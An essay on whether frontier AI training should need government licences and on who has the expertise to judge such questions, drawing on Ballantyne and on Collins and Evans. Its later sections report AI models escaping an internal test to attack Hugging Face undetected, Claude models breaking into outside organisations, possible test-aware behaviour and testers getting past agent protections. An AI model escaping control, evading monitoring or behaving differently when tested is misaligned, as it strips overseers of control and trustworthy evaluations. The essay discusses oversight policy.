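Politicians are already considering something close to this. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban "superintelligence". According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system, in which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which systems count as advanced.

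Anyone who accepts the proposal has to accept at least six things:

1. Companies' tests miss dangerous capabilities often enough to matter.
2. Someone could do serious harm with a capability that the tests missed.
3. The danger starts before release, so a licence has to cover training.
4. Milder measures would not be enough.
5. A licensing office could tell which training runs to allow.
6. Preventing the harm is worth what the licences would cost.

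Experience building models comes closest to settling whether the tests miss things. The best evidence comes from comparing what a company found before release with what people later got the same model to do. Builders know how long the testing team had and which tests it dropped for lack of time. Outside testers can say whether a test found nothing because the model is harmless or because the testers barely tried to provoke it. But a report can include much of this information. A dated list of capabilities discovered after release would help a legislator a lot, even one who had never used a chatbot.

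Judging how much harm a missed capability could do mostly requires specialists from fields other than AI. If a model gives instructions for growing a dangerous microbe, its engineers can confirm that it produces the text, but a microbiologist knows at which steps people fail even with good instructions. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, someone who defends bank networks can say whether an intruder could use the flaw to reach anything valuable.

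A reader needs no technical knowledge to find another gap in the proposal's logic. It would require a licence for training, but the reason it gives is about release, so someone could accept that reason and conclude that only release should need a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) offers a way to close the gap by noting that someone may steal or leak a model before its release, and that companies commonly use new models internally and try them on small groups first. The likelihood of theft depends on who wants the model and how well the company guards it. The builder knows where the files are and who can copy them, but a security specialist knows more about how intruders get in.

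*Frontier AI Regulation* also treats licensing as warranted only for the riskiest activities, and only where other kinds of regulation look inadequate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one milder option, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require audits and incident reports and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another is for courts to make companies pay for the damage they cause. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that lawsuits and insurance cannot replace licensing, because they assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe. This is a good argument about the worst cases but a weaker one about a fraud or a power cut, for which courts can award compensation,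 so its strength depends partly on how much of the danger comes from catastrophes. Economists and lawyers have worked on this problem for other industries, and having trained a model does not help much with it.

A licensing office would find it hard to tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Before training begins there is no model to test, and if companies with full access to their models cannot reliably find dangerous capabilities, neither can an office that relies on the same tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a company might instead submit a structured case that the planned run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do. The case would probably cover the capabilities the company expects, its security and its plans for testing. Regulators already approve some risky biological experiments and rocket launches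 in advance. The scheme depends heavily on how accurately companies can predict a model's abilities before they train it, and someone who builds models can say how accurate those predictions are.

People who study government can say whether officials would use the power well. Ball believes that by June 2026 the United States already had licensing in practice, without any known requirements. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard to apply. Fist and colleagues worry that new regulators could write rules that concentrate power in a few companies.

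Even perfect answers to all of these questions would leave the last one open. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress shows the kind of decision it involves. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it could foresee a danger, in the near future, that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic builds frontier models and proposed those figures, but nothing anyone learns by training a model explains why the casualty threshold should be 50 rather than 5 or 500. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but the poll result doesn't show how much delay people would accept.

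Sanders told the Associated Press that "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'", in an interview published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He is right if he means that voters need no technical training to decide that a risk is too high for them. But he needs help from several professions to judge whether his own bill would reduce the risk.

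### Epistemic trespassing

An engineer who has trained frontier models can speak with authority about how well the tests work, and can say something useful about what a company knows before a training run begins. She knows little more than other educated people about most of the remaining questions. The same is true of the microbiologist on insurance and the lawyer on testing.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls such people epistemic trespassers if they pass judgement on the whole question anyway. He defines trespassers as people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases such as cancer. Researchers ran trials and found no such effect, and Pauling accused the medical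 establishment of fraud and careless science.

For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack either or both. Some questions, which he calls "hybridized", draw on the evidence or skills of several fields. Why the dinosaurs died out is one such question, since it involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Hardly anyone is an expert in all the fields that a hybridized question involves, so nearly everyone who answers one with confidence is trespassing. The question of whether to license frontier AI training is at least as hybridized as the one about the dinosaurs.

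Engineers who speak on policy go outside their expertise as much as anybody. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. He called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path and said that a ban on superintelligence would be a positive change. His job may well have shown him how fast the systems are improving. But the effect of an American ban also depends on what other countries do, and a software engineer learns little about that at work. The same is true of an engineer who calls the ban unworkable.

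Philosophers overstep in the opposite direction, by making empirical claims outside their expertise. For example, a philosopher might argue that a system trained by reward will come to want reward, and will therefore deceive the people who could withhold it. Her expertise covers what it would mean for a machine to want something, and whether a wish to deceive would follow. But whether training produces such wants is an empirical question. If she has read none of the experiments, a critic who tells her "you have never trained one" is making a fair point clumsily, and would do better to ask which experiments she has read.

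Ballantyne thinks it can be proper to investigate another field's questions without being competent in it, but he objects to answering them confidently. Trespassers who realise what they are doing should usually lower their confidence, and he sees two good ways to justify being confident again. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, or they can turn to a narrower question that their own field can answer.

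An expert can also make a conditional claim. The philosopher can say that if training gives a system lasting goals, the system will have a reason to hide them. The engineer can say that if the licensing office hires competent testers, it will catch certain faults. Ballantyne counts such statements as part of the expert's own field, because the expert does not claim that the condition is true. Newspapers tend to leave out the condition, so a careful reader will look for it in the original.

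The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, complains that Ballantyne never makes a conclusive case that trespassing harms society on balance. The complaint is reasonable, since outsiders sometimes notice what specialists no longer see, and Ballantyne's examples are mostly of people who went wrong. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the opinions of others and the shape of their debate very seriously. By that standard, a philosopher who has followed the experiments and knows whose objections to worry about may do better than an engineer who has never heard the arguments for and against licensing.

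### Whether a builder's feel carries over

A builder may object that her feel for the technology helps her judge all six parts of the licence proposal, not just one. She knows how quickly a rule will go out of date, which safeguards staff will quietly switch off when a deadline is near, and when a definition in a draft bill makes no sense.

Much of this is true, and legislators should want to hear it. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, for example, would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A builder would see at once that better methods let companies train an equally able model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the models that matter. But the drafters can learn this from her in a sentence. The bill provides for changing the definition with the approval of Congress. When a builder's feel consists of facts like this one, it is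 a reason to consult her, but not to exclude people who have not built anything.

The rest of the feel is skill, which does not always transfer to a new subject. Ballantyne reviews the psychological research on this, including a 1941 study in which boys at a Cincinnati school shot BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters had explained to one group how water bends light. When they moved the target to a new depth, that group needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. What those boys had learned carried over because the new task worked in the same way as the old one.

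Other attempts at transfer failed. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a school setting. People also apply a skill where it has no use. When researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

An engineer risks the same kind of mistake when she treats a law like software that can be released early and patched when it breaks, because legislatures may take years to amend a law. She also developed her feel for training through constant correction, since she could see when a run went badly and try again. She has probably never had that kind of correction on the effects of a licence. Ballantyne compares people in her position to a classical pianist who says he can play jazz without ever having studied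 it. The sensible response is to ask the pianist to play, and the equivalent for the engineer would be to show that she had correctly predicted how some earlier rule would change what companies did.

People in other professions could make the builder's argument too. A lawyer could say that a feel for how companies behave under regulation informs every part of the proposal, including testing, because staff may test less eagerly when a bad result could lead to their employer losing its licence. She would have a point, but it wouldn't justify dismissing engineers just because they had never read a statute.

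Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass into fields outside their expertise to answer most important questions, and suggests that they should never do it alone. An engineer with a strong hunch that licensing will fail can discuss it with someone who has worked for a regulator and see whether it still seems right. If that person cannot see a basis for the hunch and the engineer cannot explain one, a legislator cannot use it.

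## What can be learned without building

Sociologists have found tacit knowledge in highly technical work, so a builder who cannot explain a hunch may still be right. If judging AI risk depends on such knowledge, outsiders could read everything the companies publish and still not know enough to judge it.

### Lasers, bombs and training runs

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new Canadian gas laser, the TEA laser. The inventors had published the design, but Collins found no laboratory that had got a copy working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. For example, one wire in the circuit had to be short, but some builders had copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered, so they could hardly have warned anyone else about it.

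Rivalry caused some of the difficulty. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) reports that laser scientists who felt obliged to show their machines to competitors were "very careful about what they said". If a visitor left without the vital detail, it may have been tacit knowledge, or the host may just have withheld it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs that simulated an explosion, but said it took years of designing and testing to know when to believe the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing bombs for long enough, the skill would be lost when the last designers died, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

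Training a large language model involves some of the same craft. In 2022 Google described how it had trained PaLM, then one of the largest such models. During training, engineers watch a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors and should fall over time. PaLM's loss jumped on about twenty occasions. The engineers found no principled way to prevent this, so each time they returned to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of text, and carried on. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers fed them to a copy saved at a different point, so the text alone did not cause the problem. Meta reported the same year that hardware failures had forced its staff to restart the training of another model, OPT-175B, by hand at least 35 times in two months.

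An engineer who had sat through such a run in 2021 knew things that no textbook contained. But Google has since published its remedy, which can be stated in one sentence. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) uses Collins's distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up only by spending time in that group. Google's remedy was relational until it was published, and bodily skill plays little part in training a model. An outsider should worry most about the collective kind, such as a shared sense of which odd test results deserve attention and which are probably a bug.

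The studies of lasers and bombs are also about making things, which can be much harder than judging them. Anyone could tell whether a TEA laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Collins also studied the search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, where no such check existed. When the physicist Joseph Weber claimed around 1970 to have detected them, other groups looked and found nothing. But nobody could be sure what a good detector should find without first knowing whether the waves were there.

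Some claims about AI resemble the laser case. If someone says that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a tester can build such a network and let the model try. The claim that a model behaves well only because it can tell when people are testing it is closer to Weber's claim, since people disagree about what a sound test of it would be.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans argue that an outsider can acquire a group's collective knowledge through conversation. Their main example is Collins himself. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2017) recalls that for about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to almost every conference and workshop the gravitational-wave physicists held. He couldn't do their calculations, help build their detectors or contribute to their papers, so he lacked contributory expertise,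 the ability to do the work of a field. But he could discuss physics with them competently over lunch. He called this interactional expertise, which is a command of a field's language and judgements gained by talking at length with its practitioners.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish maintained that no unknown source of noise would stop LIGO reaching its planned sensitivity. He said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced the noise enough, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the machine that the big detectors would need. It had not. When Collins asked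 whether noise could depend on a change like that, Barish said "Of course," but he expected such noise to be tedious to remove, not fundamental. Collins had found a step in the argument that relied on an untested condition, though he had not shown that Barish was wrong. An outsider to AI can look for the same kind of gap by asking whether a company tested its model with the tools that customers will give it.

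Collins and Evans think a field needs practitioners. If nobody played tennis, there would be no talk about tennis to learn from. But someone who cannot play can learn from people who do. The boldest version of this idea, their strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone who learned a field entirely by talking could in principle match a practitioner on any test that involves only language. They call it a conjecture and accept that it may be false.

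People already make many technical decisions without having done the work in question. Collins (2016) points out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that managers of large projects seldom do the kinds of technical work they choose between, and that peer reviewers have rarely practised exactly what they review. He also sat in on high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where people made technical decisions by talking, without doing experiments or calculations in the room.

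### The imitation games

To test the idea, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from a group sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has probably learned a lot about how the group talks.

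Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, but most people with normal colour vision hear little about being colour-blind. Likewise, people with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, spend their lives among people who can't. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) therefore expected each minority to find it easier to pass as the majority than the reverse. The results fitted, though the groups were small. Colour-blind people could pass as people who see colours, while people without perfect pitch gave themselves away when they claimed to have it.

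In a later experiment, blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for sighted people passing as blind. One judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. A blind participant replied that players are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge would miss a gap as small as a millimetre. The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, so they had not learned this by watching tennis.

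*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) found a less clear-cut result. Eight blind and eight sighted people described crossing a road at traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to be the other kind of person, and 221 judges assessed the descriptions one at a time. Sighted judges spotted blind people pretending to be sighted more often than chance would predict, which the earlier experiment gave no reason to expect. Sighted specialists who train blind people to get about, with 13 years' experience on average, did somewhat better than other sighted judges at spotting sighted people pretending to be blind, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judges could not ask their own questions, so the game tested conversation less well than the original. Still, the study is a reason not to rely heavily on the 86 per cent, especially as Arsal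 and colleagues note that the earlier analysis treated results as independent when some people had played several roles.

Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another such physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy 2014) reports that Evans also took the test and failed. He knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years among the physicists, so his failure is some evidence that spending years among them matters.

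By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had lost. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions. One asked which kinds of telescope astronomers should use if an alert reached them a day after the event. Nine people answered, and the markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32. The table shows average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject | Marked by Collins |
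|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The astronomers did little better than the social scientists, although one of them had heard gravitational-wave talks for years and read the field's papers for committees. A programmer who has never worked on language models may be in much the same position on AI.

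The two social scientists new to the subject gave everyone roughly the same mark. Two markers cannot prove much, but their results suggest that newcomers may struggle to tell whether a fluent witness is an expert.

Collins marked his own answers too generously, and when he looked into why, he found that his knowledge was out of date. One question asked what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins gave an answer that had been correct ten years earlier, and thought the physicists had all got it wrong. They had changed their minds since he learned the subject, and now blamed tiny ripples in the ground more than shifts in the density of the air.

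### Too lenient, or too strict?

Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima think that deep understanding has to come from practice. *A thousand words is worth a picture* is Collins and Evans's reply to their critique. Ribeiro and Lima distinguish between people who only talk about a practice, people who also observe it, and people who do it. They say there is "not a single example" of anyone gaining full interactional expertise from talk alone. Collins himself had visited the detectors. They also give the judges much of the credit for the colour-blind results. A colour-blind judge knows that other people wrongly believe he reads traffic lights by their position, and can catch a pretender by asking about it.

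Collins and Evans accept that the judge matters, but reply that the only way a colour-blind person can have learned what other people believe is by talking to them. As for the visits, people who visit a detector mostly see concrete covers, steel tubes and screens, and only one visit, to a detector in Tokyo, taught Collins some physics. Many people thought that light scattering off the inside of that detector's main tube was causing unexplained noise. His host told him that this was wrong, because knocking the tube made no difference to the output. Collins later used this to change the mind of LIGO's project manager. The project manager had not knocked the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he had done so himself.

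They admit that it is extremely hard to prove that anyone learned a field from talk alone, and the blind participants are the closest they have come to proving it. The dispute matters less for AI than it might, because almost anyone can use a model and many people can test one, so outsiders seldom have to rely on talk.

In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Mads Goddiksen says he thinks the requirement of long immersion is too strict. He finds the distinction between the two kinds of expertise useful but vague and inconsistent in places, and sees no reason in principle why someone could not gain a basic form of interactional expertise from written sources. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte grant that reading can help to some extent, but object that it doesn't teach a person which papers the field ignores. In 1996, for example, Weber published a respectable-looking paper linking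 his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it, because physicists had long since stopped believing Weber. An outsider relying on written sources might have based an argument on the paper.

Plaisance and Kennedy also want a looser standard, but they object to the imitation game, which tests whether someone can pass for a specialist. They point to the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical researchers and got them to change how they ran drug trials. The activists might well have failed an imitation game, since they criticised the medical establishment and did not talk like people with doctorates. Plaisance and Kennedy would instead ask whether someone can hold a fruitful conversation with specialists.

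Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement, and agree that it would be too harsh. They worry about how anyone would apply the looser standard. Some parents became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. They had watched the symptoms appear and cared more than anybody, but this did not tell them whether the vaccine was the cause. Plaisance and Kennedy do require fluency in the field's language, but people who lack it often believe they have it, so somebody else has to check.

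### What passing does not prove

A person who passes an imitation game has shown that she knows what specialists would say. Specialists are usually right about settled questions. When they disagree, she may be able to put each side's case very well without knowing which side is right. She may also have absorbed a mistake that the whole group makes. Collins remarks that one can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. Someone could likewise learn to talk fluently about AI risk by spending ten years among people convinced that AI will kill everyone, or among people convinced that it is harmless.

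The game also leaves out part of the work, since Collins's first test banned mathematical questions. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, objects to this. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his job. The reviewer would rather have a technical paper checked by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test. The astronomers' low marks are only weak evidence against this view, because nobody asked them to find a mistake in a calculation. If the dispute is about the statistics in a company's safety report, a statistician who has never met an AI engineer may be the best person to ask.

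Collins did not think that holding his own against Barish entitled him to a say in how to build LIGO. He believed that decisions in a field of interest only to specialists should stay with the specialists, who have to answer for them. But he imagined an exception in which gravitational waves gave cancer to people who lived near power lines. Interactional experts might then deserve more influence, because they could raise doubts that the physicists had set aside to get on with their work. The evidence would be the same, but the physicists might describe their uncertainty differently once lives depended on it. Disputes about AI risk are much more like this imaginary case than like the real LIGO.

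### Sheep farmers and missile engineers

Specialists can also lack experience that other people have. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep. Officials at first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. The scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does, but plants kept absorbing it from the peaty soil of the hills.

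The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had ignored much of what they knew. Officials advised feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said hill sheep would not eat. The scientists also tested a mineral treatment on sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would do badly when fenced in, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the trial.

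These farmers couldn't have discussed the chemistry of caesium, so they lacked interactional expertise in the scientists' field. In Collins and Evans's view, the farmers had contributory expertise in keeping sheep, and the scientists needed enough interactional expertise in farming to use it. AI companies can be in the same position as the scientists. A benefits caseworker knows which applicants leave a form half empty, and why. An engineer who has never spoken to a caseworker may badly misjudge how an automated system will treat those applicants.

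MacKenzie noticed another effect of distance in his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced a missile's accuracy figures knew how much judgement had gone into them, and had doubts. People who relied on the missiles but had no part in producing the figures were the most confident. People who distrusted the whole programme, or preferred a rival weapon such as the bomber, had the most doubts. MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty with a dip in the middle, which he called the certainty trough.

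The curve is a sketch based on interviews rather than a measurement, and it may not fit every technology. If it fits AI, someone who has spent years deploying a model bought from another company could be surer of its safety tests than the people who ran them. She would have hands-on experience, but of using the model rather than testing it. A legislator who hears a confident figure should find out who produced it and ask that person how far to trust it.

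### What a non-builder has to do

An outsider needs immersion only when a claim depends on specialists' unwritten judgement, for example about whether a strange result is a bug.

In the cases that Collins and Evans discuss, this took a long time. The blind participants had spent most of their lives among sighted people, and Collins passed his first test after nearly a decade. Sociologists doing ordinary fieldwork spend one or two years with the group they study. In 2004, Collins put the time needed at months or years. None of these figures comes from the field of AI.

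Few legislators can spare even one year. *Developing a Theoretical Scaffolding for Interactional Competence* describes a more modest aim for humanities scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists, which is to become "conversational and knowledgeable" without becoming fluent. That may be enough to ask experts good questions and follow their answers, but it doesn't justify overruling them.

Someone who wants to go further should talk regularly with people who build and test models at more than one company, including some who disagree with each other. She should also use the models herself, and ask the specialists which well-known papers they disregard and why. Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim this kind of expertise ask themselves which questions they would fail and whether those failures undermine what they are saying. It would be safer to have someone else test them. A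 parliamentary committee, for example, could ask an outside tester to write eight questions, have its adviser and two engineers answer them, and have other engineers mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

The adviser would also have to keep up. In September 2015, when LIGO picked up its first gravitational wave, Collins went through the emails he had saved from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew roughly 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40, and could have guessed which messages to take seriously. He thought he could catch up on the physics with a few telephone calls, but that getting to know the people again would take years.

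## Information held inside companies, and what outside testers can find

The physicists let Collins receive their emails, but AI companies let very few outsiders read theirs. Someone with the skill to judge a claim about a frontier model may therefore still be unable to see the evidence for it.

Lack of skill and lack of access need different remedies. Someone who cannot tell a good safety test from a bad one needs training or an expert to trust. Someone who can, but has seen only the final score, needs the test records, which the company could provide immediately. Asking a critic whether she could judge the claim if she had the records shows which problem she has. If she could, the objection "you haven't seen what we have seen" is a complaint about the company's secrecy.

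The company may have good reasons for that secrecy, since its records may contain customers' private messages or an unfixed security flaw. But its claim that internal tests show the model is safe is only testimony if nobody outside may read the tests. A company's refusal to publish a test also doesn't show that the model failed it. Courts face a similar problem when a judge bars a qualified expert from seeing a company's source code.

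Access also affects who acquires the skill. A company that admits no outside testers can truthfully keep saying that hardly anyone outside is qualified, because few outsiders have had the chance to learn. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would require audits, would create a profession of outside verifiers.

### What insiders can see

Staff at a frontier company can find out what data a model learned from and how its behaviour changed during training. They can use models long before release, including some the company never releases. They can read the results of internal tests that went badly or were never finished. They can also read logs of incidents in which a model did something it should not have, and ask the colleagues who were there. Few employees are likely to see all of this, but the company as a whole has it.

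Companies publish some of this information. A system card, usually published with a new model, typically summarises tests for dangerous abilities and for bad behaviour such as deception, and describes the safeguards. In a risk report, a company uses such evidence to argue how much danger remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with a Californian law, explains how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A reader can judge whether the procedures are sensible, but not whether staff followed them in a particular case.

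Even an accurate disclosure may not answer a critic's question. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on openness, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it collects web pages with a program named GPTBot, which website owners can block. That does not help a researcher who suspects that a model saw the answers to a safety test during training.

Published tests may also describe conditions that differ from those inside the company. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought the results companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. Claude models, for example, broke into three outside organisations during tests, and Anthropic acknowledged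 that it had been running them without the monitoring it applies to public versions. A system card could accurately describe the model customers get but leave out this kind of risk.

### What each level of access can check

An evaluator may have no more access than a customer, or nearly as much as an employee. Each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the evaluator can use or read | Claims she can check | What she still cannot tell |
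|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether it works as advertised, and whether people can get round its safeguards | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Models with the safeguards off, including unreleased ones, and their written reasoning | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | How it came to have that ability |
| The model's internal numbers, and copies saved during training | When a behaviour appeared, and sometimes what inside the model produces it | Whether the company noticed |
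| Training data, test results and incident logs | Whether the published results are a fair selection, and how often things go wrong | Why staff decided as they did |
| Staff, their messages and their offices | Whether the company keeps its own safety rules | How later models will behave |

Suppose a company says its model does not deceive users. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions might refute the claim by catching it in a lie, but even a thousand honest answers would not prove the claim, because the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, as this evaluator does.

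If the evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, she can look for signs of a plan to mislead. But this text may leave out things that influenced the answer. If she has copies of the model saved at different stages of training, she can see whether deception became more common. The training records may show that the company was accidentally rewarding it. She has to talk to the staff or read their messages to each other to find out whether anyone noticed the deception and released the model anyway.

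More access does not solve every problem. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the AI companies also admit that evaluation science cannot yet ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. An insider who says that his company's tests prove a model will be safe in the world is therefore claiming more than his access allows him to know.

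Outside testers can sometimes find flaws that a company has missed, even with modest access. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI, the US government's testing body, on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Early access helped CAISI's testers understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used these to take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

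The outside testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, because OpenAI had built in other protections. They then found a way past those protections, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had released the product on the understanding that its protections would hold. The testers combined knowledge of ordinary computer security with knowledge of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). OpenAI's staff could see far more of the product but had missed the flaws. This account comes from OpenAI, which had some interest in advertising the partnership but little in exaggerating the flaws.

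### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company could study what happened on its own computers, but it didn't have the records of where the agent came from. Days later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's (2026) letter to Sam Altman.

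Two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test. Fortune (2026) reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased research model. An outside expert could have tested everything OpenAI sold without ever using the research model.

Having the records did not mean that anyone at OpenAI knew what was in them. Gioino reports that the company had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. If someone had claimed in early July that OpenAI could lose track of its own agents, an employee might have answered that outsiders didn't know how closely the company watched them. The employee would have been wrong to dismiss the claim, despite having more access than the critic.

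METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, then investigated with access that OpenAI granted. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research at first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had too much material to review in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that there were no good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when many work together.

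The dispute over what OpenAI had disclosed continued after the investigation. In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal cited new evidence that the agents' activities went well beyond the company's earlier account, and reports that it had restricted independent auditing. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are allegations, but a court can order a company to produce records that METR could only request.

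### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models develop in training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. An evaluator with that access could check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which testing the finished product cannot show.

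Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and control what they write.
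2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few reasons such as security and privacy.
4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, by suing them for example.
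5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company, and Accenture has a good deal with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. That looks like exactly what the signatories wanted to rule out. Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluation work, but the letter forbids only payment that depends on the findings. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

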